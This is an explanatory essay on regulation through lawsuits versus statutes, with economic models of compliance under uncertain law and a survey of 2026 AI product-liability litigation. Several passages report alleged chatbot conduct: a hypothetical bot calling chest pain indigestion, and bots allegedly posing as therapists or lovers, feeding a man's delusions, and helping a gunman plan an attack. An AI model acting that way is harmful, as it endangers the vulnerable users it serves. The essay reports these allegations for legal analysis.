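# Regulation by Litigation and Regulation by Statute: How Unsettled Case Law Shapes Compliance in AI and Technology Firms

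## What regulation by litigation and regulation by statute are

Regulation by litigation is the use of lawsuits, or settlements that companies sign under threat of lawsuits, to set rules for an industry's future conduct. Under regulation by statute, a legislature passes a law, an agency usually writes more detailed rules, and companies can read what they must do before they act. Most American industries operate under a mixture of the two, as do companies that sell AI products.

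Kessler (2010), in the *Introduction* to a collection of economic studies, describes regulation by litigation and regulation by statute as ways to control market failures, roughly the harms that private bargaining leaves uncorrected. Under regulation by statute, specialists in an agency write fairly specific rules, give notice of them, take comments and answer to elected politicians. In litigation, generalist judges, some of whom hold office for life, apply broad standards to the disputes that come before them. They don't have to give the public advance notice of a decision, but the losing party can appeal it.

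Suppose a man with chest pain describes his symptoms to a company's public chatbot and asks whether he should go to hospital. The chatbot replies that the pain is probably indigestion and recommends an antacid and some sleep. The man dies of a heart attack that night.

### The case in the courts

His widow sues, alleging a tort, which is a civil wrong other than breach of contract for which the injured person (or here the family) can seek compensation. Tort law is mostly state law. Judges developed many of its basic principles one case at a time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). The law found in judges' decisions is called case law.

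She would probably make two claims. The first is negligence, the tort of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. It has four elements: the company owed her husband a duty, it breached that duty, he suffered an injury that the law recognizes, and the breach caused the injury. Her claim could fail on causation alone. She must show that he would have lived if the chatbot had not answered as it did, though he might have gone to bed anyway, and that the company could reasonably have foreseen such a result. Much of the argument would concern the standard of care, the level of precaution that a court will treat as reasonable.

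Her other claim is product liability, which makes a seller or maker liable for harm from a defective product. It is the best-known kind of strict liability, which means liability no matter how careful the defendant was. She would have to prove that the chatbot was defective when the company sold it and that the defect caused the death. She would also have to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product, which the company would surely dispute.

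Before any trial, each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony in a stage called discovery. The widow's lawyers would ask for the company's test results, its internal messages about medical questions and its record of earlier complaints. In federal court, the judge would also examine the qualifications and methods of expert witnesses, such as a cardiologist and a machine-learning engineer, before deciding whether they could testify.

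The case then ends in a verdict or, more often, a settlement. A jury that finds for the widow awards compensatory damages, and perhaps punitive damages if the company behaved egregiously. Neither a verdict nor a settlement is a precedent, meaning a decision that later courts must follow or at least weigh. Precedents come from judges' written rulings, especially those of appeals courts. If the company appeals, and the appeals court holds that the maker of a chatbot owes a duty of care to users who ask it medical questions, the lower courts of that state must follow the ruling. The company still knows only that one answer to one man fell short, not how much care is enough.

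If ten thousand families have similar claims, courts can handle them together. In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same kind of claim, and the result binds the whole group, usually except those who opt out. If the injuries differ too much for a class action, federal courts can consolidate the separate suits. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation (2019), a body of seven federal judges that Congress created in 1968, transfers cases with common factual questions to a single judge, who runs discovery and makes pretrial rulings for all of them. Cases not resolved at this stage return to the courts they came from.

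Multidistrict proceedings can be very large. On July 1, 2026, 68,435 cases over Johnson & Johnson talcum powder were pending before one New Jersey judge, according to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *MDL Statistics Report* (2026). Consolidated cases made up 38 percent of the federal civil docket in 2019 and about 59 percent at a later count given by the panel's chair in *Inside the JPML*.

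No judge can try so many cases, so the court typically picks a few for test trials, or "bellwethers", whose verdicts help both sides estimate what the other cases are worth. State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states, may also sue, for instance to recover a state's spending on medical care.

Mass litigation of this kind usually ends in a group settlement, which can act as regulation. For example, the chatbot company might pay the families and also promise to show an emergency number whenever a user mentions chest pain, and to admit an outside auditor every year. If its main competitors face the same suits and make the same promises, those promises become in effect a rule for the industry, even though no legislature wrote them.

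### The same case under a statute

Suppose instead that, before the man types his question, legislators pass a bill on health advice from chatbots and direct an agency to work out the details. The agency publishes a draft rule, hears from companies, doctors and patient groups, revises the draft and issues a final version, which opponents can challenge in court. Say the final rule requires a chatbot to display an emergency number before any other text when a user reports any of twenty listed symptoms. An inspector asks the chatbot test questions, it fails on three of the symptoms, and the agency fines the company.

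The attraction of regulation by statute is that it can impose a rule before anyone dies. But a rule that lists twenty symptoms doesn't cover a twenty-first. The government collects the fine, so a bereaved family would still have to sue in tort for compensation unless the statute gave it another remedy. Obeying the rule wouldn't necessarily protect the company in that suit. Kessler notes that courts have admitted regulatory compliance as evidence in some negligence cases without treating it as a universal defense.

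### Rules and standards

The two routes tend to produce different kinds of command. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, illustrates the difference with speed limits. A limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule, because the driver's speed alone determines the legal result. A law against driving faster "than is reasonable" is a standard, because someone has to consider the road, weather and traffic to decide, usually afterwards, whether the driver broke it. In the chatbot case, the duty to display an emergency number is a rule, and the duty to take reasonable care with medical questions is a standard. Korobkin places negligence close to a pure standard, because it specifies no fact that automatically makes a defendant liable or not liable.

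The choice between a rule and a standard determines who works out what the law requires in a given situation, and when. Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules typically cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for the court that judges them later. He added that people are more likely to comply with a rule when they can learn cheaply how it applies to them. A company under a standard has to pay lawyers and engineers to predict what a jury will decide. However, Korobkin points out that a standard that requires only what others in the trade do can be easier to follow than a complicated rule.

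Court decisions can turn a standard into a rule, or a rule into a standard. Korobkin imagines a law that requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. One court decides that an apartment without heat fails the test. If the next court relies on that decision and treats every unheated apartment as uninhabitable, part of the standard has become a rule. A rule such as a speed limit can become a standard when judges excuse so many drivers, for so many reasons, that nobody can predict who will be punished.

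Both courts and legislatures create rules as well as standards. Legislatures often write standards into statutes with words like "reasonable". Judges also make rules, and Kessler cites the one that entitles a criminal suspect to a probable-cause hearing within 48 hours of arrest.

Company takeovers are a rare case in which both forms regulate the same problem. A "break fee" is a payment that a takeover target promises a bidder if another buyer wins. American courts review these fees after the fact under a general duty of loyalty and care to shareholders, whereas a British regulatory body caps them at a fixed level. John Coates, whose study Kessler summarizes, compared 2,579 bids from 1989 to 2008. In Britain, fees were lower and more deals drew competing bids, but fewer bids were completed. Coates declined to say which country was better off, and his comparison probably could not have settled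 that question because the two countries differ in many other ways.

### Where the phrase came from

Robert Reich, President Bill Clinton's former secretary of labor, gave the idea its best-known slogan when he wrote in a February 1999 USA Today column that "the era of regulation through litigation has just begun". Congress had dropped a tobacco bill, and the state attorneys general had then settled with the cigarette companies for $246 billion. Cities were suing gunmakers, campaigners were suing clothing companies over sweatshops, and the federal government was suing Microsoft instead of writing new rules on market power in technology.

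Reich was never enthusiastic about regulation by litigation. The column concedes that judges lack the expert staffs of agencies and that a settlement may not serve the public, and concludes that regulating this way is perhaps "better than not regulating at all." Within a year he was more critical. In the *American Prospect* in January 2000, he called the legal grounds of the tobacco and gun suits "stretches, to say the least", in a passage that Overlawyered's *From the archives* reprints. He also complained that no judge would ever scrutinize the theories behind the suits, because the government aimed to frighten the industries into a deal. FreedomWorks' *Liberals See the Light on Lawsuit Abuse* quotes that complaint approvingly.

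Opponents of the suits quickly took up the phrase. The Manhattan Institute's *Regulation Through Litigation* records two conferences on the subject, one in June 1999 and one in February 2000, the second held with the Federalist Society and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Big Government Lawsuits* (1999) records a Senate hearing, held between the two conferences, on whether "policy-driven lawsuits" served the public interest. Scholarly work followed, including Viscusi's *Regulation through Litigation* (2002), which collected case studies of tobacco, guns, lead paint, breast implants and health insurers, and described lawsuits as a financial lever for extracting negotiated policies with less public input than ordinary regulation allows.

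*Regulation by Litigation* (Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak, 2008), an article drawn from the book of the same name, makes the fullest case against the practice. It criticizes cases in which a regulator, or a group of private lawyers, sues nearly every major company in an industry at once, threatens a catastrophe that none of them can risk, and accepts a settlement full of detailed rules for the future. Those who make rules this way avoid the notice, comment and court review that bind an agency. They may also gain powers that nobody gave them. No attorney general can impose a tax, yet the tobacco settlement worked like one, and the Environmental Protection Agency used a suit against diesel-engine makers to bring in standards earlier than Congress allowed. Courts examine a settlement less closely than a contested case because nobody is arguing against it. The terms also bind only the companies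 that sign, so newcomers can undercut those companies.

On this account, neither the widow's suit nor an ordinary enforcement action is regulation by litigation. The agency is enforcing the law if it sues General Motors over the meaning of a clean-air provision, but it is probably regulating if it sues eight carmakers together to change how they all behave next year.

Morriss and colleagues also claim that regulation by litigation has no public benefits, since a legislature or an agency could have adopted the same measures. That does not follow, because a legislature's power to act is poor evidence that it will, and Congress had declined to act on most of Reich's examples. Kessler says such settlements might improve welfare where politicians have ignored a real risk, but might reduce it where attorneys general usurp the legislature's authority or plaintiffs' lawyers extort money from business.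 The procedural objection applies in either case. In March 2000 the gunmaker Smith & Wesson agreed to safety measures that had stalled in Congress, as the National Journal's *Guns and Tobacco* noted, and a reader who approves of the measures can still dislike how they came about.

### Mixed arrangements

As Kessler explains, Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, proposed classifying any legal regime by four questions: whether it acts before or after the harm, whether it uses rules or standards, whether experts or generalists run it, and whether enforcement is public or private. Real regimes fall somewhere in the middle on each. Four arrangements matter most to a technology company.

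| Arrangement | Who decides what it requires | When a company can know | Who enforces it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-made standard, such as negligence | Judges and juries, case by case | Largely after the harm | Injured people | Everyone under that state's law |
| Vague statute with private suits | The legislature chooses the words, courts the meaning | In outline before, in detail after | Individuals, often alongside the state | Everyone the statute covers |
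| Detailed statute with an agency | The legislature and the agency | Before acting | The agency, by inspection and fine | Everyone the statute covers |
| Settlement terms | The negotiating parties, sometimes with a judge's approval | On signing | The parties, through the court | Those who sign |

The vague statute fits least well into a simple contrast between courts and legislatures. It usually comes with a private right of action, which lets individuals, and not only the government, sue over a violation. If the chatbot law required companies only to use "reasonable safeguards" and let users sue, the widow's lawyers would be arguing about much the same things as in a negligence case. Even agencies sometimes work like courts. Morriss and colleagues point out that the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees relations between American employers and unions, has long made nearly all its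 policy by deciding individual disputes. Lawyers read its decisions much as they read case law.

Legislatures can rewrite tort law, for example by capping damages. Congress can also displace state tort claims with federal law, which lawyers call preemption. Depending on how it is drafted, a federal statute may displace all state law on a subject or leave parts of it in force, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 1988 a federal compensation program sharply reduced the liability of vaccine makers. In 2005 Congress responded to the cities' suits against the gun industry by giving the industry broad immunity.

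The largest such rewriting was workers' compensation, under which employees gave up the right to sue their employers for negligence in return for payment regardless of fault. Every state adopted a version between 1910 and 1948. Texas kept participation optional, and in recent decades some large employers there have left the system, so their workers can sue them. In a survey by Alison Morantz, which Kessler summarizes, large multistate companies that had left reported lower costs and less litigation than under the statute.

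## How a firm responds when it cannot tell what the law requires

Legal uncertainty is a firm's inability to tell, when it acts, how a court will later judge the act. The chatbot company in the widow's case faced this uncertainty because nobody could tell it beforehand how much care with medical questions was enough. Vague law sometimes "chills" business, meaning that firms stay well clear of anything a court might punish, but it does not always do so. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, showed that a firm unsure of the law may take either more precaution than is best for society as a whole (overcompliance) or less (undercompliance). The result depends largely on how unsure the firm is and how courts calculate damages.

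### The Calfee and Craswell model

The firm chooses one number, x, which measures how risky its conduct is. Calfee and Craswell use the example of a railroad whose engines throw sparks into neighboring fields. The railroad can lower the risk of fire by running fewer trains or buying better spark arresters. For the chatbot, x might be the share of messages about chest pain that get a dangerously reassuring answer.

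B(x) is the firm's benefit from running a risk of x, before it pays any damages. Because precautions cost money, B(x) rises with x, but at a decreasing rate. L(x) is the expected harm to other people, which rises at an increasing rate. The best level of risk for society is x*, where B(x) − L(x) is largest. At x*, a little more risk would add as much to the firm's benefit as to the expected harm to others, so B′(x*) = L′(x*), where the prime marks a rate of change.

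A court compares x with a legal standard, z. The firm pays for all the harm, L(x), if x is above z, and pays nothing otherwise. If the firm knows that z equals x*, it chooses x*. A lower x would give up benefits without reducing what the firm pays, and a higher x would make it pay for harm that exceeds its gain.

Now suppose the firm learns z only after it has acted. Beforehand it knows how likely each possible standard is, and F(x) is the probability that the standard turns out to be below x, which is also the probability that a firm choosing x will be liable. Calfee and Craswell assume that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome. It therefore maximizes

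B(x) − F(x)L(x).

A small increase in x changes this by B′(x) − F(x)L′(x) − F′(x)L(x). At the social optimum B′ equals L′, so the change there is

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*).

If this expression is positive, the firm gains by running more risk than x*, and it undercomplies. If it is negative, the firm overcomplies.

The first term comes from the chance of escaping liability. Extra risk adds L′(x*) to the expected harm, but with probability 1 − F(x*) the court will find the firm's conduct lawful and someone else will bear that harm. For the same reason, fines deter fare dodgers poorly when inspectors are rare.

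The second term is the firm's reward for looking safer. Cutting its risk slightly lowers the firm's chance of being held liable by F′(x*), and a firm that isn't held liable avoids the whole bill, L(x*), including the part for harm that even an ideally careful firm would have caused. A small precaution can therefore save the firm far more than the harm it prevents.

### A worked example

Let the firm's benefit be B(x) = 20x − x² and the harm to others be L(x) = x². The net benefit to society, B(x) − L(x) = 20x − 2x², is greatest at x = 5. With no law, the firm would choose x = 10, where B is greatest. Suppose every standard from 5 − w to 5 + w is equally likely. Courts are then right on average, and a larger w means the firm is less sure which standard they will apply.

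At the optimum, F is 1/2, F′ is 1/(2w), L′ is 10 and L is 25, so the test comes to 5 − 12.5/w, which is negative when w is below 2.5 and positive when w is above it. When w = 1, F(x) = (x − 4)/2 for x between 4 and 6, so the firm's expected profit in that range is 20x + x² − x³/2. The slope of expected profit, 20 + 2x − 1.5x², reaches zero at about x = 4.38, which is the level the firm chooses. The other entries in the table come from the same calculation.

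| Uncertainty (w) | Possible standards | Risk chosen if the firm pays for all harm | Its chance of being liable | Risk chosen if it pays only for harm above the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0% | 5 |
| 1 | 4 to 6 | 4.38 | 19% | 5.58 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 to 7.5 | 5 | 50% | 5.93 |
| 4 | 1 to 9 | 5.33 | 54% | 6.10 |

When uncertainty is moderate (w = 1), cutting x by a tenth lowers the chance of liability by five percentage points, which is well worth the expense. When uncertainty is great (w = 4), the same cut lowers it by only 1.25 points. The firm's conduct then has little effect on whether it is liable, so it has less reason to spend money on care. In this example, the firm is too cautious under moderate uncertainty and not cautious enough under great uncertainty, so legal ambiguity does not always chill conduct.

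Courts' errors can distort compliance even when they are equally likely in either direction. The effect also depends on how much harm remains at the optimal level of compliance. Calfee and Craswell find overcompliance likely where that harm is large, and undercompliance most likely where the best policy is to cut the risk nearly to zero.

The last column of the table shows that the result depends heavily on the damages rule. Suppose a court charges the firm only L(x) − L(z), the harm above what a lawful firm would have caused. A slight violation then costs almost nothing, so the firm no longer gains by looking safer. The test reduces to [1 − F(x*)]L′(x*), which is never negative, so the firm doesn't overcomply at any level of uncertainty.

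Courts have used both rules. According to Calfee and Craswell, they often subtract the unavoidable harm when they know exactly how much there would have been, but when a precaution only changes the odds of an accident, they sometimes hold a careless defendant liable for every accident. The chatbot company's incentive would therefore depend largely on how courts treat causation. Its situation is close to the third column if it pays for every death that follows a bad answer, and closer to the last column if courts reliably excuse it from liability for deaths that a lawful chatbot would not have prevented.

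Economists traditionally recommend dividing damages by the probability of punishment, to make up for the defendants who escape. In the example, that probability is 1/2 at the optimum, so damages should double. This works if the firm pays only for harm above the standard. If it pays for all harm and w is 1, doubling damages pushes the firm down to 4, the strictest standard any court might set. Bringing it to the optimum of 5 would instead require multiplying damages by about 0.57. A legislature that adds double or triple damages to a vague statute may therefore worsen overcompliance.

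Raising or lowering the standard could also correct the firm's choice, but Calfee and Craswell concede that very little is known about how changing jury instructions, for example, affects what juries decide.

Many injured people never sue. If only half of injured people sue, the firm facing standards between 4 and 6 moves from 4.38 to 5.16 and undercomplies instead of overcomplying. A defense based on the victim's own fault has a similar effect, because it lowers the firm's chance of paying no matter how careful the firm has been.

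### Whether uncertainty costs the firm money

A firm may care more about its own profit than about the social optimum. In the worked example, its expected profit is 75 under a clear standard, 64.8 when w is 1, 62.5 when w is 2.5 and 62.8 when w is 4. Making an unclear standard somewhat clearer therefore does not always raise the firm's profit.

Baker and Raskolnikov (2017), in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that a firm's response to legal uncertainty depends on what is uncertain and how the law is enforced. They start by observing that regulators and private plaintiffs focus on the worst violations, which are easier to prove and may bring in more money.

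In their model the firm chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, at a cost c(e), and the law turns out to require an effort of a. If the firm falls short, the probability of enforcement equals the shortfall, a − e. With a sanction of S, the firm minimizes

c(e) + S × (the average of a − e, counting it as zero whenever e is enough).

If a firm's effort is 0.5 and the law certainly requires 0.6, the shortfall is 0.1, and so is the chance of enforcement. If the law is equally likely to require 0.4 or 0.8, the average requirement is still 0.6, but the chance of enforcement rises to half of 0.3, or 0.15. The firm gets no reward for exceeding the lenient standard, but the strict one increases its shortfall. Baker and Raskolnikov prove that uncertainty leaves the firm worse off even if it adjusts its effort. The same holds if enforcement is certain and the penalty grows with the shortfall, or if the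 law is clear but the regulator measures the firm's conduct with error.

Unlike uncertainty about the law, uncertainty about the inspection rate or the size of the penalty does not hurt a risk-neutral firm as long as the averages stay the same, because the firm cares only about those averages. The published article limits this result to variation unrelated to the firm's conduct, such as changes in an agency's budget. An agency that wants to keep firms uncertain would therefore harm them less by being secretive about its inspections than by being vague about the law.

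Firms can even gain from vague law when they need permission before acting. Suppose a cautious regulator approves a plan with a probability equal to the margin by which its effort exceeds the requirement, e − a, and refuses any plan that falls short. A plan with an effort of 0.5 has a 0.1 chance of approval if the requirement is certainly 0.4, but a 0.15 chance if the requirement is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. The regulator would already refuse the plan at 0.6, so a stricter requirement than that would not reduce the firm's chance any further.

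As evidence, Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions. Three-quarters said they would accept higher taxes in exchange for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. That fits the model, but it could also reflect managers' dislike of risk, and respondents did not have to pay the higher taxes they said they would accept.

### How sure a firm chooses to be

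Lawyers tell a client how likely its position is to survive a challenge. They seldom know the socially optimal level of the activity in question. In *Probabilistic Compliance*, Raskolnikov (2017) rebuilds the theory of compliance around the probability that a position will survive.

He imagines a company that will gain $100 million from a sale if the sale is tax-free. To qualify, it must transfer "substantially all" of its assets. Its lawyers' best guess is that this means 60 percent, though they think the true figure is probably between 50 and 70 percent and almost certainly between 40 and 80. As the company transfers more, its chance of qualifying therefore rises slowly at first, steeply through the middle of the range, and slowly again near the top. Each additional transfer costs the company something, so it stops when the added chance of qualifying is no longer worth the cost.

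In one of Raskolnikov's simulations, the law becomes clearer in two steps. The company's effort rises from 0.58 to 0.60 and then falls to 0.55, while its chance of success rises from 70 to 84 to 98 percent. When the legal standard is clearer, the company can leave a smaller margin and still be safer. He finds the same pattern when he reruns Calfee and Craswell's simulations. In one, the socially optimal level of risk is 500. As the standard deviation of the possible standards (a measure of their spread) falls from 400 to 100, the firm reduces its risk from 500 to 407, which is overcautious, and its chance of being judged lawful rises from 50 to 82 percent.

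Raskolnikov argues that when agencies leave law vague to frighten people, a tactic American lawyers call *in terrorem*, officials see companies doing more and wrongly conclude that they are complying more. This criticism seems right if the aim is to get companies to obey the law. It is less persuasive if the aim is to prevent harm, since a company that runs a risk of 407 does less damage than one that runs a risk of 500, however a court would rule on either. Raskolnikov doesn't claim that more compliance is always better for society.

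One model predicts that a firm expecting scrutiny will usually choose a position with a better than even chance of success. Tax practice supports this. Tax lawyers grade their formal opinions by the chance that a position will succeed. A "will" opinion means roughly 85 to 95 percent, a "should" opinion 65 to 85 percent, and "more likely than not" just over half. Public companies rarely go ahead with a tax-free reorganization without at least a "should" opinion. In 2016 the law firm Latham & Watkins refused to give a "should" opinion on a $33 billion merger between two energy companies, Williams and Energy Transfer. A Delaware court found the refusal reasonable and let Energy Transfer withdraw.

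Legal advice may also make companies bolder over time. Lawyers who work on the same vague term talk to one another and settle on a common reading, and they come to feel certain of it even though no court or agency has confirmed it. Their clients also press for the reading that costs them least. Suppose lawyers first say that transferring 80 percent of the assets "should" be enough to satisfy the term. Several deals close on that basis, and the government doesn't object. The lawyers then start saying that 80 percent "will" be enough and that somewhat less "should" be.

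In what Raskolnikov calls a rather extreme example, this drift cuts the true chance of success from 91 to 19 percent. He admits that the account is somewhat speculative, based on his own years in practice and conversations with other lawyers. If he is right, an agency can correct the drift by clarifying the law or by reminding everyone that it is still unclear. The Securities and Exchange Commission gave such a reminder when it warned accountants that a misstatement of under 5 percent could still be "material", despite their rule of thumb to the contrary.

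### Whether one vague standard can suit different firms

Calfee and Craswell assume that all firms have the same costs and benefits. But a large company with a safety team may be able to test a chatbot cheaply, while a startup can't. *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) argues that vagueness can help the law deal with such differences.

They begin with a clear standard set at the right level for a firm with average costs of care. Nearly every firm does exactly what the standard requires. Firms that could cheaply do more have no reason to, and many with above-average costs do more than is worthwhile. In their numerical example, every firm meets the standard exactly unless its costs exceed four times the average, which is true of fewer than 5 percent of firms.

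Uncertainty about the law keeps firms from bunching at the same level of care in two ways. The first, smoothing, occurs because liability no longer drops to zero at a known point. More care always lowers the chance of liability somewhat, so firms that can take care at low cost take more of it. The second, projection, occurs because a firm that knows it must act "reasonably", but not what is reasonable for the average firm, will guess partly from its own situation. A firm with low testing costs will suppose that others have them too and expect a strict standard, while a firm with high testing costs will expect a lenient one. These beliefs are mistaken, but they move each firm toward the level of care that suits its own costs.

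The benefit of legal uncertainty depends on how much there is. In Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's example of smoothing, a little uncertainty is worse than a clear rule because it mainly causes overcompliance. A moderate amount lowers the total cost of accidents and precautions almost to the ideal, and a great deal makes every firm careless. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci say the net effect is hard to generalize about because it depends on how firms' costs are distributed.

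Projection can also backfire if the law penalizes "abnormally dangerous" activities, because a firm with a dangerous product may take its own level of danger as normal. Experience may also correct firms' mistaken beliefs. Those beliefs probably wouldn't last long in an industry where a few law firms advise most of the companies, because, on Raskolnikov's account, lawyers quickly converge on a common reading of the law.

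*Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen* makes a related case for blurring the line between legal and illegal acts. A blurred line discourages some acts that benefit a firm little and encourages others that benefit it a lot. An exact line can't do this, because it is the same however much the act is worth to the firm.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume a risk-neutral firm. This assumption may fit a large company whose shareholders own many other stocks, but it fits less well for a founder whose whole wealth is in one product. Calfee and Craswell show that risk aversion pushes a firm toward overcompliance when it would have to pay for all the harm it causes. Raskolnikov warns that the effect is hard to calculate because the usual approximations work only for small risks or certain probability distributions. He adds that lawyers tend to be less confident in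 a 50 percent estimate than in a 95 percent one, which gives a risk-averse client another reason to pay for the safer position.

Reputation probably also pushes firms toward more compliance. If a firm loses customers when it loses a case, even a slight violation becomes expensive, and the firm gains more by looking safer. In the worked example with w at 4, the firm undercomplies, but it overcomplies if each court finding against it brings a reputational loss of more than 15 on top of damages of about 25.

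The risk of bankruptcy can make a firm more careful or less careful. Baker and Raskolnikov note that a firm may act cautiously to avoid it. But a firm with few assets may ignore the part of a large judgment that it can't pay. In the earlier case where w is 1, the firm chose 4.38. If the most it could pay is 30, it does better to choose 10, the risk it would run with no law. Its expected payoff is then 70 instead of 64.8, while the harm to others is 100. The same vague standard could thus make an established company too careful and a thinly funded competitor reckless.

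Raskolnikov also reports a failure of his model, which predicts that firms will simply break the law once the chance of detection falls below about 10 percent. Many taxpayers whose chance of an audit is even lower, including sophisticated ones, take much more cautious positions than they need to. Something outside the model must be restraining them, perhaps concern for their reputation or a dislike of breaking the law.

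The models also assume that a firm can adjust its precautions gradually, although real precautions often involve large steps, such as hiring a medical review team or withdrawing a feature. Raskolnikov points out that a sudden jump in cost can make a firm stop before the next step, leaving it with a legal position that is more likely to lose than to win. Calfee and Craswell assume that the firm is already in business and stays there, whereas a real firm can respond to uncertain law by never entering the market.

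## What courts have and have not settled about AI products

An AI company faces more legal uncertainty on some questions than on others, though Calfee and Craswell treat that uncertainty as a single quantity. The company's lawyer must first sort the questions into those that courts have settled, those on which courts lean one way, and those that remain open. As of December 2026, courts have settled almost none of them. One federal appeals court has ruled on copying for AI training, in a case about a legal search tool. Nearly all the other rulings come from trial judges, many of whom decided only that a lawsuit could continue.

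### How much each kind of decision tells a company

A complaint contains one side's allegations. A company can learn from it what plaintiffs' lawyers are looking for, but no judge has yet agreed with any of it.

The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would then give the plaintiff a remedy. A plaintiff who survives the motion can demand documents in discovery and a higher price in settlement, so the ruling greatly affects the defendant's costs, but it is weak evidence of who will win. The *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), from the law firm Katten, makes this point about *Bouck v. Meta*, a 2026 ruling on AI tools for advertisers. The judge made no factual findings, the decision doesn't bind other courts, and the appeals court may never affirm it.

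Summary judgment carries more weight, because a judge who grants it has looked at the evidence and found that no reasonable jury could decide otherwise. Other judges can still disagree. A verdict shows how one jury saw one set of facts, and a settlement shows what a defendant would pay to avoid a verdict. Only an appeals court can settle a point of law for companies outside the case, and its ruling binds only the courts beneath it. Most federal appeals courts, known as circuits, cover a few states each.

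### The chatbot injury cases

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, which had licensed its technology. She alleged that Character Technologies had programmed its chatbots to pose as real people, licensed therapists and adult lovers, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025).

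In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others proceed. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that supports Garcia, stresses that the judge also kept the founders and Google in the case. She found that the founders were personally involved in the product, and she ruled it sufficient to allege that Google had given significant help while knowing of the danger. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. The best-known ruling on chatbot injuries therefore remains one trial judge's view of unproven allegations, and no appeals court will review it.

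The largest group of cases concerns OpenAI's ChatGPT. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines plead strict product liability and negligence, each for defective design and for failure to warn.

In February 2026 a California court put *Raine* and other suits into one coordinated proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which works much like federal multidistrict litigation. The suits came from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties, and Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that the court found common questions of law and fact in them. The order determines which judge will hear the cases and doesn't address their merits. The proceeding had twelve cases at that point, and the Volokh Conspiracy's *The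 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, breaks down the eight that the plaintiffs' motion described. Five of the eight concerned deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, and only two of those who died were minors. A company therefore can't assume that keeping minors off its chatbot would prevent such suits.

Plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco on October 14, 2026, and their lawyers expect those suits to join the proceeding. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Apparently no jury has yet decided a chatbot death case.

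Emily Lyons filed a related suit against OpenAI in federal court in December 2025 over a murder-suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had fed a mentally ill man's delusions. OpenAI asked the judge to pause or dismiss the suit because a state case covered similar ground. The judge refused in April 2026 because the state case might not resolve everything, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The ruling concerns only where the parties may litigate, but it means that two courts could reach different conclusions about the same events.

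### Product, speech and Section 230

Judge Conway treated Character.AI's app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for her claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. That distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, whose whole function is conversation. In the case of the man with chest pain, the advice to take an antacid looks like content, while the lack of any check for medical emergencies looks like design, so his widow's lawyers would base their complaint on the missing check.

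OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is a software-based service, not a product, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In their Axios column, *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) write that courts are treating chatbots "as products, not speech." Courts are moving in that direction, but one ruling on a motion to dismiss is weak support for their claim.

The question of whether AI is a product may also get more attention than it deserves, because a plaintiff who loses on it can usually still sue for negligence. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, that negligence is a better fit for general-purpose AI than product liability. Product liability fits poorly where a developer releases a model for free as open source or uses it only internally.

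The defendants in *Garcia* argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, even output that allegedly leads to a suicide. Futurism reported that Judge Conway said they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", but she did not hold that such output can never be protected. Even the Social Media Victims Law Center, which is on Garcia's side, explains in *AI Chatbot Lawsuit Clears Key Legal Hurdle in Landmark Case* that the judge thought it too early to decide.

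The free speech defense has since come up again in a federal suit in Florida, brought by the widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and that free speech can't shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Defamation suits raise a variant of the issue, since the First Amendment has never protected every false statement. In July 2026 a Delaware judge considered Google's motion to dismiss a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck. Starbuck alleges, based on the chatbot's own output, that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the judge thought it premature to rule this out and left the novel questions about AI for later.

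Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Whether it covers AI output seems to depend on how much of the content the AI wrote. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, compares three rulings from the federal trial court in Northern California. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the company used generative AI only to moderate content, and the court held that Section 230 still protected it. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck*, Meta's tools allegedly enhanced or revised advertisements, and the court found that Section 230 might not protect that activity.

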